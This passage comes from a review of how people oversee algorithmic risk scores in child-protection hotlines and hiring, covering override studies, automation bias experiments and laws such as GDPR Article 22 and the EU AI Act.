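Relying on the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it. Grimon and Mills report that, without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the score, this gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The paper's estimates also suggest that the tool halved the gaps in hospital-recorded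 harm between groups. This result appeared highly significant in earlier versions because of a misused statistical command, but the corrected estimates are also consistent with no change.

Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre, not Grimon and Mills, built the tool. The centre also ran the randomisation and supplied the scores. The trial was part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, her colleague on the Allegheny tool.

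### Scores that lose their effect

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less intrusive type of assessment. They found no such effect for high-risk families, and the effects they did find were small and faded over time.

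The study's design is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced, but the researchers acknowledge in the limitations section that they could not make this comparison. Timestamps were unreliable, so they could not tell morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average scores were the same. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the tool mainly reduced investigations. The gap may exist because reports that arrive overnight differ from those that arrive during the school day. The strongest evidence that the tool had little effect is that the county's overall decision rates barely changed when it was introduced.

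The fading occurred even as workers' recorded use of the score increased. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers either learned from the tool or learned to disregard it. They also mention that the tool may have become less accurate. The first explanation would mean that workers' unaided decisions had improved, a good result for the county, while the second would mean that the county was paying for scores that workers recorded but ignored.

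The display may also have mattered. The county did not attach recommendations to scores, but the screen sorted families into five risk categories, coloured from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared families just above and just below each border between categories. They found no jump at most borders, but families just inside red were more likely than those just inside orange to get an investigation, and more likely to get a formal one. Some workers may therefore have read red as advice to investigate, in which case whoever chose the border between orange and red was setting policy.

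In another recent trial, workers followed the score more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors saw the score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though part of that fall could be automatic, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the referral. The contrast with Colorado suggests that the effect of a score depends on which decision it informs and what else the decision makers know.

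### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Before Allegheny County adopted its risk-scoring tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who analysed nearly 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019, estimate that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. Among families with the same score and similar allegations, they estimate that it cut a gap of 6.4 points by about half. The gap in removals from home within three months also shrank by about half, although that estimate is less certain.

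Most of the narrowing in the racial gap came from families with scores of 18 to 20, for whom the software usually selected an investigation by default. Across all families, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among these high-scoring families. Screeners who saw only a number seem to have drifted back towards their old habits, as the teams in Haim and Vaithianathan's county may have done. The default kept its effect because screeners still needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-scoring report. The managers who designed that rule therefore bear much of the responsibility for the narrower gap, and for any investigations of the wrong families that the rule causes.

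The racial gap narrowed partly because more high-risk white families were investigated. Removals within six months of a dismissed report fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that decisions improved for both groups. But they judge screeners' decisions by whether officials later removed the child, so if officials are too quick to remove children from certain families, decisions to investigate those families will look more accurate than they were. Among high-scoring reports, the share that led to an investigation but no removal also rose, which is a drawback unless the visits helped the families.

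Two of the study's authors helped build the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. They disclose these ties and report that the gap later widened again, a finding that would not help sell the tool, but the study is still not an outside audit.

In a 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues gave workers more of the credit for reducing those disparities. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Cheng's team compared the decisions screeners made with the tool to those the tool would have made alone. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites this work as a sign that overrides in child welfare may reduce racial disparities, whereas judges' overrides can make them worse.

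The two findings are compatible because they have different baselines. Suppose the racial gap is 11 points when screeners work alone, 8 points when they work with the tool, and would be 15 points if the tool decided alone. The tool then reduces the screeners' gap by 3 points, and the screeners reduce the tool's gap by 7 points. Cheng and colleagues' baseline, the tool deciding alone, is hypothetical because the county never intended to use it that way. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the label widened racial gaps.

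### Secrecy and pressure

Critics of these tools object to secret scores as well as inaccurate ones. The Associated Press reported that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they can never be sure what part the algorithm played in their case. A parent whose score was wrong because of a software fault could not find out and challenge it. The screener is the family's main protection against such an error at this stage, and the family cannot check how carefully she looked.

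The faulty scores of 2016 and 2017 show the limits of that protection. Workers seem to have offset many of the errors one family at a time without discovering the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found it if the screen had displayed the facts behind each score. But they also warn that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, the practice that had allowed them to offset the errors.

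Another objection is that the tools expose poor families to more scrutiny, because people who rely on public services leave more records for a model to use. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no link between a neighbourhood's poverty and the share of its high-risk cases that workers investigated. But they compared only families who already had high scores, so the comparison would miss any effect of poverty on the scores themselves. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research on 121 counties where agencies used such tools later, during investigations. There the tools narrowed racial gaps but may have increased intervention in poor families. Concerns about race led Oregon to stop using its algorithm and contributed to California's decision to abandon a planned one.

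The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that screeners always keep their discretion, and that one aim of the tool is to spare low-risk families an intrusive visit. But discretion protects families only if screeners feel free to use it, and they may not always. Haim and Vaithianathan note that agencies have an incentive to investigate too much, because a missed case brings bad publicity and political pressure. Screeners in Allegheny heard about a mistake only in the rare cases where a child died or nearly died, so all their feedback was about reports they should not have dismissed.

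The tool may add to this pressure. Before 2016, the county could not tell whether a screener had looked at a family's records. Now it has a record of the score shown to her. If a child dies after she dismisses a report with a high score, reviewers can see that she rejected a warning. The approval rule makes dismissal more trouble, but it also means that a supervisor shares responsibility for the decision, which may reassure a screener who is confident that the label is wrong. Workers still obtained approval to dismiss about a third of the labelled cases.

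Haim and Vaithianathan include work by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in the research that stresses workers' autonomy and warns that these tools could displace human judgement. How often that happens cannot be determined from records of decisions, because when a screener investigates a wrongly labelled family, the record looks the same whether the label persuaded her, she was afraid to be seen rejecting it, or the call worried her anyway. A county could learn more by waiving the approval rule in a random share of cases and seeing whether dismissals rise.

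### Why these workers may oversee the tool better than judges do

The workers in Allegheny County and Colorado knew what the caller had said and could open the records that the software summarised. The designers of the Colorado tool deliberately left the current allegation out of the score for workers to assess, and trained them with examples in which the score should not decide the case. One example was a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate however low the score. Workers who know exactly what a tool leaves out have a good reason to depart from it in some cases and not in others. Extra information helps only people who can interpret it, however. The mid-Atlantic bail judges also had private information, but many of them gave weight to the wrong things.

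Time may also matter. The Colorado teams took 15 minutes or more over about a quarter of their cases, whereas the video hearings in the mid-Atlantic city lasted less than five. The teams also had to decide unanimously, so a worker who wanted to accept or reject a score had to persuade colleagues who had heard the same allegation. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced some gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but they could not detect a larger effect on harm. The county also did not assign team sizes at random. Group discussion is unlikely to explain the results in Allegheny County, where a screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor reviews it.

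None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, and together they do not guarantee a useful tool. The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also had teams, family records and a score that ignored the current allegation, yet its tool had little effect.

Experience from before the tool may be the hardest condition to preserve. The Allegheny screeners whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had learned to read raw records before any software summarised them. Staff who join after a tool's launch might never learn to do this, and turnover in child protection is high. The researchers ask whether these recruits would catch errors as well as their predecessors did. A county could test this by having some new screeners work without scores for their first few months, then comparing how often they and other recruits catch errors planted in practice cases.

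## Do recruiters check hiring algorithms or copy them?

Recruiters often see only the applicants that software has ranked near the top, whereas hotline screeners handle every report, whatever its score. A recruiter may therefore carry out an algorithm's choices without ever reading its recommendations. How much recruiters check these tools depends partly on how many applicants the software shows them.

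### Where software enters hiring

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening applications, interviewing and making an offer. Software can recommend people at several of these stages. Ranking tools order candidates by predicted fit. Screening tools score each application or mark it as a pass or fail. Interview tools score recorded answers, and some now conduct the interview.

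Most employers say a person is involved in screening applicants. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder figure that only 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without human review. But recruiters who can open every application on a ranked list may still read only those near the top.

An employer cannot see how rejected applicants would have done in the job, just as a court cannot see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In hiring, those rejected are usually the great majority. An employer who hires 10 people from 1,000 applicants has no outcomes for 99 per cent of them. If the tool ranks a good applicant too low and she succeeds elsewhere, the employer has no record of it, so a later version trained on the employer's records can't learn from the mistake. An employer could hire a few low-ranked applicants at random and see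 how they do, but this would cost money whenever the tool was right.

### How a shortlist limits human choice

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 10 jobs, and 100 of them would do the work well. Software puts 50 people on a shortlist, 20 of whom are in the good group. A recruiter with perfect judgement then picks 10 of those 20. She has turned down 40 of the 50 people on the shortlist, which looks like an override rate of 80 per cent. But she could not have hired any of the 80 good applicants the software left off the shortlist.

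Real shortlists can be much shorter than this. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 37,000 people applied for a junior software job. Only 70 of them, about one in 530, reached a live interview with a human. The researchers randomly assigned 30 per cent of applicants to a "traditional" route, in which recruiters chose finalists from résumés that an algorithm had already scored. The rest went to a route in which an AI interviewed applicants and recruiters chose finalists from its reports. About three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it.

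Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, also found that many applicants drop out when asked for a recorded interview. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. When they asked applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, 85 per cent did, but 40 per cent completed a recorded interview when asked for one. The best-qualified applicants dropped out in large numbers too, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish.

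Professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool then scored the completed interviews separately. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. If women make up 30 per cent of the recruiters' shortlist and 40 per cent of the AI's, a manager who treats men and women identically will still hire about 30 per cent women from the first list and 40 per cent from the second.

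### Recruiters who overrode a job test

The best evidence on recruiters overriding algorithms in real hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 firms that filled the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their personality, computer skills and reasoning, and a fairly simple algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

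Turnover is expensive in these jobs. The median worker left after 99 days, and workers spent their first weeks in paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. They estimate that workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer. For jobs that had already ended, the estimate is about 14 per cent.

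Hoffman and colleagues count an exception each time a recruiter hires someone with a lower rating over someone with a higher one, then divide the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose three applicants rated green and two with the lower yellow rating apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. She has passed over two greens for one yellow, which makes two exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, she would have passed over three greens for each, which would make six, the maximum. Her exception rate is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent, although half of her hires were yellow. Across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants, the average rate was 22 per cent.

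Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. If recruiters made exceptions only when they had useful private information, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. The test also lengthened job tenure less where exceptions were common. The gain was about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9 per cent at locations one standard deviation above average.

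Recruiters might have made exceptions for good reasons that job tenure doesn't capture, such as hiring people who would leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive people. Poor management by the recruiters is also an unlikely explanation, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

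A more serious problem is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns down the job, a recruiter who then hires a yellow appears to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where recruiters were less likely to run out of greens. They also compared the people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same recruiter passed over at first but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14 per cent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer, which could be chance. This comparison may make the test look better than it is, because it leaves out the high-rated applicants whom recruiters rejected for good, perhaps because they interviewed badly.

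Like the mid-Atlantic bail judges, the recruiters had private information and on average used it badly. A recruiter may still make some excellent exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that discretion may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### Does better AI make recruiters careless?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions because checking its advice takes effort.

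Suppose a recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision and 0 from a wrong one. If she studies the application carefully, she always decides correctly, but the effort lowers her payoff to 0.8. Following an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time would give her an expected payoff of 0.75, so she studies the application instead. If the employer buys an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, following it gives her 0.85, so she stops checking. She is better off than before, but the employer is worse off because 15 per cent of her decisions are now wrong.

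In general, the recruiter checks a case when the AI's chance of being wrong is high enough to justify the effort. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI is more likely to be right about some applicants than others, and a more precise AI lets her safely skip checking more cases. As the AI improves, her accuracy therefore falls and then rises. She is always right with a useless AI, because she checks everything, and with a perfect one, but makes mistakes with anything in between. The model doesn't include blame. She copies the AI to save effort, even if copying doesn't protect her reputation.

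The result relies on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort will find the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that the same tension would remain if effort improved accuracy without making it perfect. But if careful recruiters are right less often than the AI, an employer may have nothing to gain by keeping them attentive.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide whom to interview for a software job. They were told to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' decisions even on applicants they rejected. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

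Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Everyone judged four résumés alone, then eight practice résumés with feedback and, if they had one, their AI. Only the last 32 résumés counted. The table combines the study's estimated effects with the averages for recruiters who had no AI, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

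| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | How often they followed it | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | – | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the better AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim that better AI led to worse decisions depends on a second measure, which gives recruiters more credit for being confident when they are right. On its scale of 1 to 10, recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 7.4 and those with the better AI about 7.2, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

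The effect on time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI made recruiters spend 10 seconds longer than usual, but they did not open significantly more of the résumé.

The 53 per cent figure is also puzzlingly low. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time and ignores an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time would still agree with it in about 61 per cent of cases, if their errors were independent. Either the recruiters sometimes disagreed with the weaker AI on purpose, or the study counted "following" more strictly than simple agreement.

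### How people retell the experiment

Ethan Mollick wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, checked this claim against the underlying paper's results and found that recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those without AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

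Collins also points out that the retelling omits the most important comparison. The better AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74 per cent of the time, so their overrides lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. With the weaker AI, the good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

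That conclusion is reasonable for the task in the experiment, but the task favoured the AI. Software engineers had built the two imperfect AIs to predict maths scores from the same survey data. The recruiters had no interviews or references, and had instructions to ignore everything except mathematics. So the experiment removed most of the private information that might justify overriding the AI in a real job search.

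Collins doubts that the difference between the two AIs would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". If the weaker AI's description made people more careful, an employer could get the same effect by describing a good tool more modestly.

### Copying a biased recommendation

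Wilson and colleagues tested whether people would notice that an AI favoured one race. They recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The final sample had 528 participants, who completed 1,526 usable hiring scenarios. Participants did not need recruiting experience, and they most commonly reported a little experience of hiring or managing people.

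In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, so participants who rejected that candidate had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. In the "severe" condition, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. In the "moderate" condition, the researchers based its recommendations on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés.

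Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was severely biased towards either group, they favoured that group about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and about 85 per cent for low-status jobs. With moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it in some conditions.

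These figures probably overstate how far recruiters would follow biased advice in practice. The researchers deliberately made the candidates equally good, so participants had little besides the AI's advice to break the tie. The experiment does show how a biased tool can produce discrimination through people who have no racial preference. Each choice looks defensible alone because the chosen candidate is qualified. Finding the pattern requires comparing many decisions, which a recruiter filling one vacancy can't do.

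Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with ideas such as high status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. These participants chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, about 13 per cent more often than those who had not taken the test first. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues report no significant change in how closely people followed the AI. The test may have shifted people's preferences a little without making them better at checking the AI's advice.

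### Professionals with money at stake

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

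Some professionals chose between two applicants on their own. Others also saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, or from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers warned those who saw the generic AI's grades that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Even so, professionals followed the two AIs equally often, in about 55 per cent of cases according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference summary. Choosing at random would match the AI half the time.

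Despite this low figure, the AI did change whom the professionals chose. When working alone, they favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, people tended to choose the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, but this tendency was just as strong without AI. The researchers describe the professionals as overriding the fair AI to suit their own preferences, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports.

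Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, so anyone who resisted the discriminatory one for the sake of fairness probably earned less. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

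The professionals followed the advice far less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Their experience could explain the gap, but so could any of three features of their task: they had money at stake, they could see differences between the applicants, and they chose between two people instead of filling three places from a nearly equal group.

### When AI interviews and humans decide

AI can also influence hiring by collecting the information that humans use to decide. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* studied this with a recruitment company and 70,000 applicants. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The study randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human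 recruiters then evaluated the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

According to the 2025 abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews raised job offers by 12 per cent, job starts by 18 per cent and the number still employed after 30 days by 17 per cent. All three figures are shares of everyone who applied, so the people who started work were about as likely to last a month whether a person or an AI had interviewed them. The recruiters thus hired more people without a visible loss of quality.

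Recruiters also seem to have read the AI's interviews with some care. They took about twice as long to review one as to review a human's, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But the AI gave them interviews to evaluate rather than recommendations, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have overridden a recommendation.

In Aka and colleagues' experiment, the final interviewers did not know whether a candidate had come through the AI route or the résumé route, so they could judge candidates independently rather than simply copy an earlier score. They turned down nearly half of the AI route's finalists, passing 54 per cent of them, compared with 34 per cent from the résumé route. With 35 people in each group, that is about 19 against 12, and the difference could be due to chance. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1,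 the company that makes the AI interviewer.

The recruiters studied by Avery and colleagues never saw the AI's scores, so they judged applicants independently of the AI. The study found that the AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' careers a year later. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer tended to anchor the marks for the rest.

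But the career measures were whether applicants had found a new job, had left unemployment or held a senior post. These partly reflect other employers' decisions. More than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work because the tool also rated them highly at another company. Part of the AI's apparent ability to predict careers could therefore reflect its own influence on hiring. Data on how well people did their jobs would avoid this problem.

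### What recruiters say about their own control

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals about generative AI in late 2025. The recruiters generally insisted that they made the final decisions, and some said that AI did only minor tasks. Yet they described using it to define the qualifications for a job, write the scoring guide for interviews and summarise what candidates had said. The researchers call AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions.

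A recruiter might ask a chatbot what to look for in a sales manager, then score every applicant herself against its list. If the list demands a degree that the job doesn't need, she will reject good applicants, and an audit of her decisions would find no recommendation about them that she could have overridden. She is right to feel in charge of the scoring, but the criteria came from the chatbot.

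Many of the recruiters also had little say over whether to use AI, because managers demanded it and applicants' own use of AI created more work. Several worried about losing skills, a problem Surati and colleagues found was worst among junior staff. The researchers interviewed a small group, most of whom they found by sending 560 invitations, and interviews alone cannot measure how many hiring decisions AI changed.

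### What is known about override rates in hiring

The available figures measure different things, and only the first comes from real hiring decisions.

| Study | Who decided | What counts as departing from the advice | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Recruiters filling real jobs at 15 firms | Hiring someone while a higher-rated applicant goes unhired | 22% of the possible maximum |
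| Dell'Acqua, better AI | Freelance recruiters judging test résumés | Not following the AI's answer | 26% |
| Dell'Acqua, weaker AI | The same | The same | 47% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human resources and banking professionals | Choosing the applicant the AI graded lower | 45% |
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | Online participants | Favouring the racial group the AI did not | 9–15% |

Hoffman and colleagues' data are about a decade old and concern a three-colour test, so they are weak evidence of how recruiters treat the systems that now rank or summarise applicants. None of these studies measures how often recruiters override such a system in ordinary use. The claims that recruiters copy racial bias, or become careless when AI is good, come from experiments with artificial tasks. The evidence that overrides make hiring worse is stronger because it includes real workers, but it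 covers only low-skilled jobs.

Employers probably have several reasons not to publish better figures. Often no single company has all the records, because the vendor has the scores and the employer has the decisions. Hoffman and colleagues got both from a vendor that insisted on anonymity, but still could not see who had received an offer. Publishing is also legally risky. Applicants have already sued the software company Workday over its screening tools, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low override rate to argue that nobody checks the software, or a high one to question whom the recruiters made exceptions for. Even an accurate override rate would omit applicants ranked so low that nobody opened their applications, because no human made a decision about them.

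## Whom do law and public policy hold responsible?

Many laws let an agency or company use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person makes or reviews the final decision. Lawmakers who set this condition assume that the reviewer will catch the algorithm's mistakes, but many judges and recruiters miss them. The condition also affects who must answer for a mistake, because a named employee made or approved the decision that caused the harm.

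### A sentencing score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting, and a judge who had seen his COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison. He appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret and he could not challenge it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores as long as they exercised their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. Indiana's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2010.

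Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the Wisconsin court contradicted itself. The court praised risk tools for improving sentences, which they can do only by changing them, yet it upheld this sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the scores.

The court allowed a score to inform a sentence but not determine it. That distinction is hard to apply. Suppose a judge would give a man four years without a score, and gives him five after reading that he is high risk. She weighed many factors, so the score only informed her decision, but he will serve the fifth year because of it. An appeal court has little besides her word to show what she would have done without the score, and she may not know. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments seemed unaware that a score had changed how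 they weighed risk.

### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

With several exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Regulators reject a literal reading of the rule, which would let a company avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and Britain's regulator says that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it.

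In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A woman whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have made anyone explain her score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

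A company that produces a score can therefore be responsible in Europe for a decision that someone else signs. The ruling doesn't specify how heavily the decision must rely on the score. Green notes that European guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, but the Dane County trial showed that agreement is a poor test of influence. A regulator could learn more by having the bank withhold the score in a random sample of cases.

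### The AI Act and its delay

The EU's AI Act not only requires human review of "high-risk" systems but also tries to make that review possible. These systems include CV-sorting software, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Under Article 14, reproduced by activeMind.legal, the company that supplies such a system must enable reviewers to understand its limits, interpret its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that give people recommendations.

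Awareness is a modest goal, since a person can know about automation bias and still be prone to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can display a warning, but the employer sets a recruiter's deadline for reading 400 applications. The Act does require employers and agencies to choose reviewers with suitable training and authority. The analysis also suggests that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning appeared on the screen, but not whether the recruiter was aware of the bias when she dismissed the warning.

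None of this binds employers or their vendors yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026) postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards on how companies should comply. By October they had published one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

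Most of the Act's other rules apply as of December 2026, including a ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether an individual will commit a crime. The ban has its own version of the human-reviewer condition, since it exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on facts about a crime. A European employer who sorts CVs with AI today must comply with Article 22 of the privacy law, but will have no duties under Article 14 for another year.

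### How much human involvement is enough in American hiring?

In the United States, who is held responsible depends on the place and sometimes on the agency. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit, and notice to applicants, for software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this covers only employers who rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

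California's privacy agency treats a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no such person is involved, a business covered by the state's privacy law must notify applicants and meet other duties from January 2027. The state's civil rights regulations on employment, in force since October 2025, also cover software that only helps a human decide. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, covered any AI output that assists in a decision and can alter it. Legislators postponed that law before it took effect.

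Suppose a recruiter reads every application and treats the software's score as the second most important of four criteria. New York's audit rule would not apply to her employer, and neither would California's privacy rule if she understands the score and can reject it. California's civil rights rule and Colorado's original law would both apply.

A narrow definition leaves employers to decide whether they are covered. New York City can fine violators up to $1,500 a day, but a state audit in December 2025 found serious weaknesses in its enforcement. Mills (2026) also notes this problem in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. Connecticut has a simpler rule, under which employers, according to Mills, have been barred since 1 October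 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### Can applicants sue the vendor?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In February 2023, he sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied the software.

Judge Rita Lin was evidently worried that this reply could leave nobody responsible. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, she asked the lawyers who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out every applicant who had attended a historically Black college. An employer who didn't know what the software did could deny intent to discriminate, and the vendor could say that it was not the applicants' employer.

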